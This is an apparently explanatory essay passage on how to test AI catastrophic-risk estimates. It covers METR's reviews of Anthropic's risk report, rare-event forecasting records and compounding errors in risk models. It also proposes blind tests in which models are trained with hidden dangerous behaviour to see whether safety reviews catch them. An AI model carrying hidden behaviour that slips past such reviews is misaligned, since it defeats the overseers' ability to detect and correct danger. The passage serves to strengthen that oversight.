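METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. This time METR had seen extensive private data, and it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. More access gave the evaluators better evidence but not a probability, and outsiders can't check most of what they saw.

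### What track record would make the numbers usable

To trust a forecaster's very small probabilities, we need a record of how well they have forecast rare events. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's benchmark, but accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001, so the scores barely differ even though the first forecast is a hundred times the second.

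A better test would use thousands of independent events that a forecaster considers very unlikely. If the forecaster gave each of about 3,000 events a probability of 1 in 10,000 and none happened, we could be 95% confident that their average probability was below 1 in 1,000. The forecasts for events of that kind would then probably be too low by no more than a factor of ten. AI models could answer that many questions much more easily than people could. Skill at predicting bankruptcies or dam failures might not carry over to AI catastrophes, so the questions should include as many AI incidents as possible.

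Analysts could test a risk model by publishing a prediction for each step before anyone measures it. They might predict that an AI model raises novices' chance of getting into a test network from 30% to 40%, and then run the experiment. The estimate for each step has to be quite accurate because the errors multiply. If all the errors in a chain of ten steps are in the same direction, an error of 26% at each step makes the total wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of a factor of two at each step makes it wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

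Safety reviews need to be tested on whether they catch dangerous models. One team could train some AI models to have hidden dangerous behaviour and mix them with ordinary ones. A second team would then carry out a normal risk assessment on each model without knowing which were dangerous. If it caught all of 12 dangerous models, we could be 95% confident only that its miss rate was at most 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require it to catch all of about 300 dangerous models, and these would have to resemble models that become dangerous by accident.

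Even a modest record like 12 out of 12 would make the numbers more useful. If one new model in five were dangerous and the review missed 22% of those, about 5% of the models that passed would be dangerous. The models that passed would then meet a target of 1 in 10,000 per year, on average, if a dangerous model had at most a 1 in 500 chance per year of causing a catastrophe and the others had almost none.
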